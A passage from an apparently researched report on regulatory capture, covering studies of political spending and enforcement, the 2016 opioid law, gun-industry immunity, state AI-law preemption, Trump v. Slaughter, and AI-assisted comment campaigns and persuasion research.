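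Heese and colleagues think the reviewers probably treat political activity as a warning sign. If the reviewers then get problems corrected early, connected companies have fewer violations left to punish, which could explain part of Correia's result without any capture. The researchers consider it less likely that the SEC's review and enforcement divisions are both captured and work together to protect connected companies. They also consider whether only enforcement is captured, since the SEC's commissioners, who are political appointees, vote on enforcement actions but not on comment letters. The researchers object that this would explain why connected companies receive as many letters as other companies, but not why they receive more.

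Both could be true, however, if reviewers are wary of connected companies while commissioners go easy on them. A comment letter takes some of a company's lawyers' time but carries no fine, so the company has little reason to use up political favors to prevent one. The EPA results fit this explanation, because connected companies there faced as many investigations as others but fewer penalties. Political spending seems to affect the decision to prosecute and the size of the penalty, but not the chance of detection.

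### Why firms spend so little

If political money works this well, firms should spend far more than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, when US campaign spending was about $200 million and the policies at stake were worth hundreds of billions. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the puzzle remained. Defense contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defense procurement.

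A 1985 vote preserved the US sugar subsidy by 267 to 146. By one estimate, a favorable vote cost about $3,000 in contributions, and the subsidy would have lost by 203 to 210 without the industry's money. The 64 votes that changed sides therefore cost $192,000 and protected more than $5 billion in transfers to the industry over five years, a return of about $26,000 per dollar.

Legal limits on contributions do not explain why other firms failed to copy the sugar producers. Only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the $10,000 maximum, and the average was $1,700. Forty percent of the 500 largest US companies had no PAC at all. If competition among politicians for money lets a few donors get a lot for a little, as some theorists suggest, other firms should have donated to get the same return.

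Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most contributions are not investments. About 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each around the 2000 election, and hardly any can have expected a personal return. They argue that people give because they enjoy taking part in politics. A working-paper version, *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (2003), reports little relationship between money and legislators' votes after allowing for differences between legislators and between their constituents.

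This answer is more convincing for votes than for penalties. Votes are public, and constituents care about many of them. Few people notice when an agency settles a case for less, so a politician can help a donor at little risk. Contributions are also the smaller part of political spending. Lambert reports that the US financial sector spent $488 million on lobbying in 2012 alone, six times what its PACs gave over a two-year election cycle.

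Lighter penalties are also worth less in advance than they seem afterward. In the study by Fulmer and colleagues, an executive who gave $10,000 a year during a fraud of average length spent about $33,000 and saved up to $518,000 in fines and lost pay. But an executive with only a 1 percent chance of ever facing charges can expect a benefit of about $5,200, which is less than the donations cost. At a 20 percent chance, the expected benefit is about $104,000. The donations therefore pay off for the minority of executives who are committing fraud.

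A similar calculation suggests that banks do not lobby mainly to avoid enforcement. Lobbying banks spent between $800,000 and $1.4 million a year on average. If $1 million lowers the chance of a severe action by 0.8 percentage points, the spending pays for itself only if such an action would cost the bank at least $125 million. Lenient supervision is probably a by-product of lobbying for other reasons, since the banks in Lambert's sample lobbied an average of 24 agencies a year, only about one of which supervised them.

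### How far the expected sanction falls

The estimates range from no effect, for a company's own lobbying at the EPA, to a halving of the chance of prosecution at the SEC. In the worked example of the firm that buys influence, capture cut the expected sanction by 80 percent, from 15 to 3. None of these studies found an average effect that large.

A partial cut in the expected sanction affects firms differently. The table uses the investment formula with the earlier values, in thousands of dollars: a gain of 10 a year from violating, upkeep of 1, a discount factor of 0.95, a reversal rate of 0.1 and no look-back penalty. It treats each estimate as a fall in the whole expected sanction, although the studies of banks and of the SEC measured only the chance of an enforcement action.

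| Fall in expected sanction | Value to a firm that would otherwise comply (normal sanction 15) | Value to a firm that violates anyway (normal sanction 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 percent (Heitz and colleagues, all close races won instead of lost) | 0 | 0.3 |
| 44.7 percent (*Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*) | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| 50 percent (Correia, for $1 million more in contributions) | 10.3 | 20.7 |

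A firm that normally complies gains nothing unless the sanction falls by more than 40 percent, because with a smaller cut, breaking the rule still costs more than it earns. A firm that already breaks the rule saves money whenever the cut exceeds the cost of maintaining its influence. A strict regulator is more valuable to win over when capture is nearly complete, but a weak regulator is more valuable at the level of influence these studies found. Ordinary political spending is therefore more likely to reduce penalties for existing violators than to turn law-abiding firms into violators.

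At these values, neither firm would pay the earlier price of 30 to influence one rule, but both might accept leniency that came free with lobbying on other subjects. A few firms may also get much larger reductions than the average, and the studies miss any firm whose influence kept its case out of the records.

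## How long lowered punishment lasts

In the investment model, influence has a fixed chance of collapsing each year, called the reversal rate. In practice, this chance depends on the kind of influence. A firm that has befriended an inspector loses its protection when the inspector retires, but one that has persuaded a legislature to take a power away from the agency stays protected until a later legislature restores that power.

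### How hard each form is to undo

The table ranks five forms of influence, starting with the easiest to undo.

| Form | Who can undo it | What slows them down |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly official | Whoever appoints the official | Often only the wait for a term to end |
| A soft policy, such as settling cases cheaply | The agency's leaders | Staff have to change their habits |
| A cut budget | The legislature, in its yearly spending law | Hiring and training inspectors takes years |
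| A statute that takes away a power | The legislature and the president | The industry needs only one chamber, or the president, to block repeal |
| An immunity from suit | The legislature and the president | The same, and victims cannot bring the cases that would expose the harm |

The order is approximate, because an agency that has written a lenient policy into a formal rule has to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking to change it, which can take longer than restoring a budget. Reversals don't always last either. For example, the FAA took away Boeing's authority to certify its own planes and has since given it back.

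An example with invented numbers shows why leniency lasts longer in a statute than under an appointed official. Suppose a president can replace a lenient agency head at will, and half of all four-year terms bring a president who wants to. The reversal rate is then about 16 percent a year. Now suppose the leniency is in a statute, and in each two-year Congress the House, the Senate and the president each favor repeal with a probability of one half. If their views are independent, all three agree in one Congress out of eight, so the reversal rate is about 6.5 percent a year. In the investment model, with no look-back penalty, the lenient official is worth 29.8 to the firm and the statute, which needs no upkeep, is worth 62.9. The firm would therefore pay more than twice as much for the statute.

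In reality, one party often wins the House, the Senate and the presidency together, so all three favor repeal more often than this. But a repeal also competes with other bills for time, and 41 of the 100 senators can usually block it.

### The 2016 opioid law

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the companies that distribute prescription painkillers, and these companies have to report suspiciously large orders. If a company failed to do so, the agency could seek a fine or start proceedings to revoke its registration, in which the company had at least 30 days to respond. In the worst cases, the agency could issue an immediate suspension order, which stopped the company's shipments of controlled drugs. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 allowed this when there was an "imminent danger" to public health or safety, a phrase Congress had not defined.

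*The drug industry's triumph over the DEA* (Higham and Bernstein, 2017), a Washington Post investigation, traces what happened to the DEA's power to suspend companies. Over a decade, the DEA brought at least 17 cases against distributors and a manufacturer and collected nearly $425 million in fines. Those companies took in hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue each year, and a former DEA supervisor called the fines "a cost of doing business". A suspension was a greater threat to them. In 2012, the agency moved to cut off a Walgreens warehouse in Florida that supplied nearly 1,000 pharmacies.

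The industry gained protection first through people, then through policy and finally through statute. In 2011 a DEA lawyer who had helped design the campaign left for a law firm and began representing drug companies. He and other industry lawyers argued that "imminent danger" was too vague to survive in court. From 2013 the DEA's own lawyers asked investigators for much more evidence before approving a case, according to several former employees, though DEA officials later said the standard had not changed. Suspension orders against doctors, pharmacies and drug companies fell from 65 in fiscal year 2011 to 8 in fiscal year 2016.

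In 2014 Representative Tom Marino introduced a bill to define the phrase. A Justice Department official said in an email that the former DEA lawyer had written the bill. The head of the DEA office that policed the industry fought it, and Marino and a co-sponsor asked for an investigation into whether he had tried to intimidate Congress. The investigation came to nothing, but the office head retired in 2015. By then the DEA had a new chief who wanted better relations with the companies.

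Marino's first version would have required "a significant and present risk of death or serious bodily harm" that was more likely than not to occur. In the final law, the *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016*, Congress defined imminent danger as "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that death, serious injury or drug abuse will occur unless the agency immediately suspends the registration. The threat must also result from the company's failure to meet its legal duties. Both chambers passed the bill without a recorded vote, and President Obama signed it on April 19, 2016.

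The most quoted figure for the industry's spending is $102 million in lobbying between 2014 and 2016. That covers every bill these companies and trade groups lobbied on, and spending on this one law was probably a small part of it. The manufacturers' association and the pharmacy chain CVS accounted for $73.3 million, while the three largest distributors and their association spent $11.2 million. Political action committees also gave at least $1.5 million to the 23 sponsors of the bill's four versions.

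#### What the law changed

The DEA's chief administrative law judge, John Mulrooney, wrote that the new definition made it "all but logically impossible" to suspend a company that broke the law. The obstacle is the word "immediate", because a distributor's pills may cause harm weeks later, after a pharmacy has sold them and someone has resold them. But the definition also counts drug abuse as a harm, and showing that a warehouse supplying a corrupt pharmacy will soon cause abuse should be easier than showing that it will soon cause a death.

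Mulrooney also objected to a clause that lets a company submit a plan to correct its failings, which he compared to letting bank robbers return the money. Congress exempted immediate suspensions from this clause, so it applies only to the slower proceedings for revoking a registration.

Most of the fall in suspension orders came before the 2016 law, so the law cannot have caused it, but the law did make it harder to return to the old practice. Until then, a bolder head of the DEA's legal office could have restored the broad reading of "imminent danger", which only Congress can do now. The agency still suspended Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana distributor, in May 2018, but it withdrew the order within weeks, after a federal judge temporarily blocked it.

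The industry said that the law would keep legitimate pain patients from losing their medicine, and groups representing those patients supported it for the same reason. Companies had long complained that they could not tell which orders the DEA considered suspicious, and a 2015 government audit found that the agency communicated poorly with them.

The DEA did not object to the final bill. A spokesman for Senator Orrin Hatch, who negotiated the bill, said the agency had proposed the new wording. But a Justice Department email called the wording "the best of the options offered to us", and a senior DEA official told Higham and Bernstein that Congress would have passed the bill with or without the agency. The agency's consent is therefore weak evidence of what it wanted, though it explains why nobody else objected, since the White House relied on the DEA's view.

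Marino withdrew as President Trump's nominee to lead national drug policy two days after the Washington Post published its investigation. Several members of Congress proposed repealing the act. In 2018 Congress raised the maximum civil fine for failing to report a suspicious order from $10,000 to $100,000 but did not change the definition. The government's September 2019 compilation lists the act as never amended, and the definition appears to still be in force despite a national scandal involving about 200,000 deaths.

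### The enforcers the law left alone

The 2016 law limited only one power of one federal agency, so states, counties and cities could still sue the distributors under their own laws, mainly by arguing that flooding a community with pills was a public nuisance and violated consumer protection law. By October 2017, 41 state attorneys general were jointly investigating the industry, and hundreds of local governments were suing. In July 2021 a group of attorneys general announced that the three largest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, would pay up to $21 billion over 18 years without admitting wrongdoing.

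The settlement also restored some of the detection that federal enforcement had lost. The distributors agreed to send their data to an independent clearinghouse, which would show them and state regulators where the drugs were going.

The payment is about 49 times what the DEA collected in a decade, but most of it comes late. If the companies pay in 18 equal yearly installments and have a discount factor of 0.95, it is worth about $14 billion at the time of the first payment. A manager deciding in 2006 whether to ship a suspicious order would have valued it at about $6.2 billion even if certain that it would come, and nobody was certain because no distributor had ever paid such a sum.

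Most of the shipments took place before 2016, so the settlement mainly punishes the companies for what they did before the new law. The weaker DEA could not protect them from other enforcers. In the investment model, such a payment is a look-back penalty. Expecting one can make capture unprofitable even if the agency stays captured.

### Immunity from suit

The gun industry also obtained protection against this kind of penalty. Starting with New Orleans and Chicago in 1998, some 30 US cities and counties sued gun manufacturers and dealers over the cost of shootings, arguing that the companies supplied the criminal market through careless sales. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against these companies for harm others cause by misusing their products. The act also required courts to dismiss pending suits of this kind. New York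 City had sued in 2000, and a federal appeals court ordered its case dismissed in 2008.

Federal regulators could not make up for the lowered punishment, because since the 1970s Congress has kept guns outside the authority of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can order recalls of products such as toasters and toys.

The act has exceptions, including for defective guns and for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children and teachers killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used the marketing exception to sue Remington, which made the rifle, and its insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Some states, starting with New York in 2021, have passed gun marketing laws meant to fit the exception. But in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously threw out a suit by Mexico, which had accused gun manufacturers of knowingly supplying drug cartels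 through rogue dealers. The court found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies aided the dealers' crimes.

In the investment model, a look-back penalty of 40 cut the value of capture from 41.4 to 15.2. A firm that could rule out such a penalty by statute would gain 26.2, on top of what it gains from a lenient regulator. The gun law is still in force after 21 years and the opioid law after 10, but the opioid distributors have paid billions and most gun companies have paid nothing.

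The 2005 law may not explain all of the difference between the two industries. Drug distributors had a federal duty to report suspicious orders, and gun makers have no equivalent. Courts had also dismissed several of the cities' suits before 2005, so many of the others might have failed without the law. It is also hard to call the law capture. It passed the Senate 65 to 31 and the House 283 to 144, with the support of millions of gun owners, and its defenders hold that a company that sells a legal product lawfully should not be liable for a stranger's crime.

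### Whether agencies get captured as they age

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle in which agencies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission become captured as they age. During gestation, which often lasts 20 years or more, people harmed by an industry campaign for a law. The new agency is aggressive but inexperienced, and the industry fights it in court with better lawyers. The campaigners then consider the matter settled and stop campaigning, while the industry remains involved. In maturity, the agency relies on precedent and tries to stay on good terms with the firms it deals with every day. In old age, it mainly protects them, until a scandal or crisis brings the campaigners back.

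Bernstein's account generalizes from history and does not explain why officials would change sides. David Martimort's *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999) offers a mechanism. Courts will not enforce a secret bargain between a firm and an agency, so each side keeps it only because it values the future relationship. A new agency and its industry have no such relationship, so bargains are hard to strike at first and become easier as the two deal with each other over the years. In Martimort's model, Congress foresees this and gives the agency less and less discretion, so the agency also becomes more bureaucratic with age.

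In the earlier example from Laffont and Tirole's model, a $2 million reward kept the agency honest when the firm had to spend $5 to give it $1 of benefit, but the reward had to be $5 million when the firm spent only $2. If 20 years of acquaintance lowered the firm's cost that much, Congress would have to more than double the reward or leave the agency fewer decisions worth buying.

The Civil Aeronautics Board at first appears to be a clear case of an agency growing old. Congress created it in 1938, and in 40 years it did not admit one new trunk airline, a large carrier on the main routes. If the chance of reversal had been 10 percent a year, influence would have had only a 1.5 percent chance of lasting that long. A rate of 2.5 percent fits better and makes influence in the investment model worth 81.4, twice as much as in the main example.

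But the board's last years contradict the theory, because the agency helped to abolish itself in its supposed old age. Senate hearings in 1975 drew attention to airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the board's control, and charged about half as much on comparable routes. The economist Alfred Kahn became the board's chairman in 1977 and let airlines cut fares and enter new routes. Congress passed a law in 1978 that phased out the board's powers, although most of the large airlines had opposed it, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

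Agencies therefore do not always become harder to reform as they age. The longer the board kept fares high, the more there was to gain from ending the policy. Fares in California also gave its critics evidence that the board could not suppress.

### Why several enforcers are harder to capture

The cheap flights existed because the board did not control every route. Similarly, a firm that has captured one enforcer can still face punishment from another. Suppose any one of several enforcers could restore the full normal sanction. Influence over each enforcer costs 30, plus 1 a year in upkeep, and has an independent 10 percent chance of collapsing each year. The other values are the same as in the investment model, with no look-back penalty.

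| Enforcers to capture | Yearly chance that at least one is lost | Value of capturing all | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 41.4 | 30 |
| 2 | 19% | 21.7 | 60 |
| 3 | 27.1% | 13.0 | 90 |

A second enforcer is enough to make the investment a clear loss. The loss is smaller than calculated if the enforcers tend to change sides together, for instance because the same party appoints them all.

Laffont and Martimort (1999) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*. Splitting the job between two regulators brings no advantage if they only want what is best for the public, but it helps if they might collude with the firm, because each has only part of the information about the firm and less discretion to use in its favor. The government then needs weaker safeguards against collusion.

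Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, proposed adding an enforcer from outside the government. They thought that a firm and a regulator who meet often can both do better by cooperating, with the firm complying willingly and the regulator forgiving small lapses. But the same familiarity makes capture easier. They would therefore give a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to take the firm to court. For the trench firm, the group might be the construction workers' union. If an inspector agreed to classify a willful violation as merely serious, the union would know and could bring the case itself.

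The firm might then try to win over the union. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that other groups should be able to compete for the union's place. Another problem for their proposal is that a third party can gain from a regulator's silence, as Laffont and Tirole found for the neighbors of a polluting plant in their model. A union might keep quiet about a hazard to save jobs. The US Clean Air Act already includes part of Ayres and Braithwaite's idea by letting private citizens sue companies that exceed emission limits.

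Having more enforcers also has drawbacks. They can punish a firm twice for one mistake or impose conflicting rules, and even a firm that wants to comply has to hire lawyers in every state. Companies that seek a single national rule rely on this argument.

### The push to override state AI laws

Preemption means a higher government's laws override a lower government's. In the United States, states write much of the law specific to AI. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it.

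Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires companies to take care that AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring, do not discriminate. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026 (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). According to the law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ joins xAI in lawsuit challenging Colorado AI Act*, Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on the company's request to suspend it. This temporarily reduced xAI's expected punishment under the law to zero, although no judge had found fault with the law.

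Minnesota kept its ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, which took effect in August 2026 with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on its own and asked for an emergency order to block the ban three days before it took effect, but the court refused. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a record of the case, attributes the refusal mainly to the company's delay. The judge also found that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favor, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed, and its argument that the ban violates free speech remains undecided.

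Congress has considered several ways to override state laws and had adopted none by early December 2026:

- In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group objected that this did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
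- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. It too would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027, and they plan many bills to restrict AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). President Trump can veto them. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favor light regulation. Divided government also protects state laws, because a bill that overrides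 them needs the votes of a Democratic Congress.

Supporters of preemption say that AI models are products for a national market, that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most, and that the country needs a single policy to stay ahead of its rivals. The Justice Department argues that Colorado's law forces companies to build ideology into their products. According to Wharton's summary, critics see a risk that commercial speed will take priority over accountability and consumer protection.

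Conflicting rules are a burden, but they justify overriding state laws only where a federal rule replaces those laws and someone enforces it. The Senate draft would at least have replaced many enforcers with one that had a strong power. The House draft would have suspended state laws on model development in return for a duty to disclose and manage risks. That suspension might also have lasted beyond its three-year limit, since in Coate and Morris's model, firms that adapt to a temporary policy gain a reason to fight for its renewal. A federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further would keep the additional enforcers, but it would not give companies the uniformity they want.

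### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress designed many federal agencies as commissions whose members the president could not dismiss over policy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five seats with seven-year terms, and its statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic members without citing any of these grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

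On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that the limit on removal violates the Constitution, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same limit. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the voters, and that officials who use this power have to answer to the president. It added that agencies free of the president often just become more subservient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, called the decision "grievously wrong". She cited the 1935 court's view that an official whom someone else can remove at will can't be relied on to stay independent of that person.

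The ruling covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections, which now stand on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). These agencies include ones that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products, where Trump has also fired Democratic members, as Michigan Public reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception because the court upheld its governors' protection on the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the institution's distinct history.

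The ruling both helps and hurts a firm that wants lasting leniency. It makes a friendly commissioner easier to remove, so an industry that has captured a commission can lose it as soon as a hostile president takes office. Even before the ruling, presidents could usually win a majority fairly soon, because the chair customarily resigns when the White House changes hands. But they could not remove the members from the other party, who had access to the agency's files and could object in public when it dropped a case.

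The larger effect is on the number of enforcers a firm must win over. In the table above, a firm that needs leniency from two independent agencies pays 60 for a benefit worth 21.7. If one White House can direct both agencies, the firm needs to influence only the White House. The same leniency is then worth 41.4, and the firm would profit at any price below that. Influence over a president may cost far more than influence over a commission, but a large company with business before many agencies could spread that cost over all of them. If a firm falls out with the White House, though, every agency may act against it at once.

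State attorneys general do not answer to the president, so the ruling does not affect their independence. They matter more as a result. If a law stopped them from enforcing AI rules, the job would now be left to federal officials, whom the president can probably dismiss, with a few exceptions.

Congress could take powers away from the agencies, although Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that a president would probably veto any bill that did so. The Congressional Research Service lists milder options. Congress could forbid a commission to act without a minimum number of members, or require more than a simple majority, so that at least one member from the minority party would have to agree. These rules would stop a president from using a commission alone, but they would also make it harder for the commission to punish anyone.

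## How AI tools speed up influence on regulators

Much of the work of influencing a regulator is following proposed rules, drafting letters and finding people willing to send them. AI tools can now do parts of this work in minutes. The best-documented campaign linked to such tools took place in Southern California in 2025, though people dispute what AI did in it.

### The California gas appliance vote

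The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. After nearly two years of work, its staff proposed rules to shift sales of home furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, and the agency expected the cleaner air to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. On June 6, 2025, the agency's board rejected the rules 7 to 5. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, the board then voted 7 to 4 to consider less strict options.

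Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

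Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, explained their methods in CiviClick's promotional interview *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. The company contacted more than half a million people from its own database and guaranteed results in advance. Halfway through, the agency amended the rules, and its staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. CiviClick started again and generated three times as many emails. If the 20,000 emails include both rounds, about 15,000 came from the second.

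In the original version of the interview, in Campaigns and Elections, Clevinger said the struggle took six months and that CiviClick had sent personalized messages, while most platforms use form letters. Officials can easily tell that thousands of identical letters come from one organized campaign, but varied messages look like thousands of separate opinions. Other companies sell the same service. OneClickPolitics' *Case Studies* advertises a built-in version of ChatGPT that varies the wording of messages to make them look less like spam or form letters.

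### What the agency could check

The agency's staff became suspicious of the emails. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent an email and three knew nothing about it.

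The agency decided that five replies were too few to support a conclusion. Even if it had chosen the 172 people at random and the five who replied were typical, three denials would be consistent with anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent of the emails being false. If everyone who didn't reply had really sent an email, the share would be less than 2 percent, or about 350 of the 20,000.

No one has proved that AI wrote any of the emails, either. Clevinger denies using it in this campaign, though he confirms that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. He has an obvious reason to deny it, but a campaign can send emails in people's names without their consent and without using AI. Klink says the emails came from real voters.

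The effect on the vote is uncertain too. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said they made a massive difference, but in an advertisement for the company he had hired. The board had other reasons to hesitate. Nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, many speakers at the meeting worried about costs, and on the day of the vote the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board passed them. Two of the seven opponents would have had to change sides for the rules to pass.

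Many of the board's members are county supervisors or city politicians, so a flood of emails from apparent constituents probably matters more to them than it would to career officials at a federal agency. One vote is not capture, which requires a lasting shift in a regulator's decisions. But the campaign helped, or at least tried, to block a rule, and a firm can't be punished for breaking a rule that was never adopted.

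Similar complaints have come from North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails that CiviClick had sent in support of a gas pipeline, and the named senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business coalition used a platform called Speak4 to send emails opposing air pollution rules, and the San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten that the named senders had not approved. According to Sierra Club (2026), an environmental organization that supported the Southern California rules, the coalition has the backing of the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66.

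### Calls for an investigation and a new law

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). An astroturf campaign is a paid campaign that poses as a popular movement. Takemura reported the same month that nobody had opened a formal investigation.

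Legislators acted sooner, and Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 on February 18, 2026, one day after the Los Angeles Times published its findings. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, he asked colleagues to imagine a city of fewer than 10,000 people receiving up to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting. Reading them at half a minute each would take one person more than ten weeks of full-time work. The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on September 30.

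GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the final text of the California law. Under it, AI systems do not count as members of the public in the state's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". Like most California laws signed in 2026, SB 1159 should take effect on January 1, 2027.

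The law would do little about a campaign like the one in Southern California. It bans only impersonation that uses AI, so if Clevinger's denial is true, it would not have covered the three emails whose supposed senders disowned them. The new section also sets no penalty, although general laws on fraud or identity theft may apply. Agencies may check submissions with the detection tools that an earlier state law requires large AI developers to provide. But *SB 1159* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes these tools as detecting AI-made images, audio and video, and most comments are text.

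Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would make participation harder without doing much about fraud. The committee then proposed adding the ban on impersonation and the protection for people who use AI themselves. These additions answer part of the objection, but an agency still has to judge how many comments are too many for an ordinary person.

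### How persuasive AI is

AI can also persuade people instead of impersonating them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

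Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling models to rely on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. More than a third of one model's effect remained a month later. Using information about each participant added less than half a point on average.

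The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When prompted to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. An official who spent ten minutes on each claim would need about four hours to check those from one nine-minute conversation. Wendy Wagner's worry that firms could overwhelm regulators with information therefore applies even to short conversations.

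Changing people's opinions does not always lead them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the first study, people who had discussed the petition with a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had discussed a neutral topic. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely. The model instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

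Signing a petition is much like emailing a regulator, so this second set of experiments is more relevant to comment campaigns than the first. A company could use AI to talk to people who already dislike a proposed rule and persuade many of them to write. Every email would be genuine, so neither a detection tool nor SB 1159's ban on impersonation would stop them. But the researchers paid participants to have these conversations, and they suspect that outside a survey the main obstacle is getting people's attention. CiviClick contacted more than half a million people and generated about four emails for every hundred people contacted.

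None of these experiments tested officials, who are probably harder to persuade because they usually know the subject, can hear from the other side, and expect a lobbyist to be partial. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a brief warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present evidence selectively helps the public resist. But detailed information was the most persuasive thing models offered, and short-staffed officials want it from industry. Elected officials also respond to public opinion, so a firm may be able to influence them by persuading the public.

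Developers' safeguards may not stop people from using AI tools to influence regulators. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told chatbots running four different models to argue about immigration or the minimum wage, and the chatbots complied in every conversation.

### Cheaper lobbying for everyone

In *Large Language Models as Lobbyists* (2023), John Nay of Stanford University tested a language model as a lobbyist. He gave GPT-3.5 the summary of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1 percent of 485 cases, compared with 52.2 percent for its immediate predecessor. Always answering "no" would have been right in 70.9 percent.

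GPT-3.5 also wrote letters to the bills' sponsors. In Nay's example, it wrote on behalf of a drug company to support a bill that would make the government negotiate the prices of medicines, perhaps including the company's own. The letter may therefore have worked against the company's interests.

Current models are far more capable, and companies now sell the steps Nay tested as a finished service. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications for new housing, ranks the grounds for objection, and writes letters and speeches for the planning committee. A couple created it after spending hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home. The Assembly committee pointed out that AI can also help people with disabilities take part.

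Nay hoped that cheaper lobbying would help nonprofits and individual citizens more than well-funded organizations. This is plausible for the reading and writing that lobbying requires, because large companies could already afford enough lawyers to do it. In the earlier example, an advocacy group's only expert needed 500 hours to read the 10,000 pages an industry had sent to an agency. A model could summarize them within a day, and the expert could spend the comment period checking the parts that matter.

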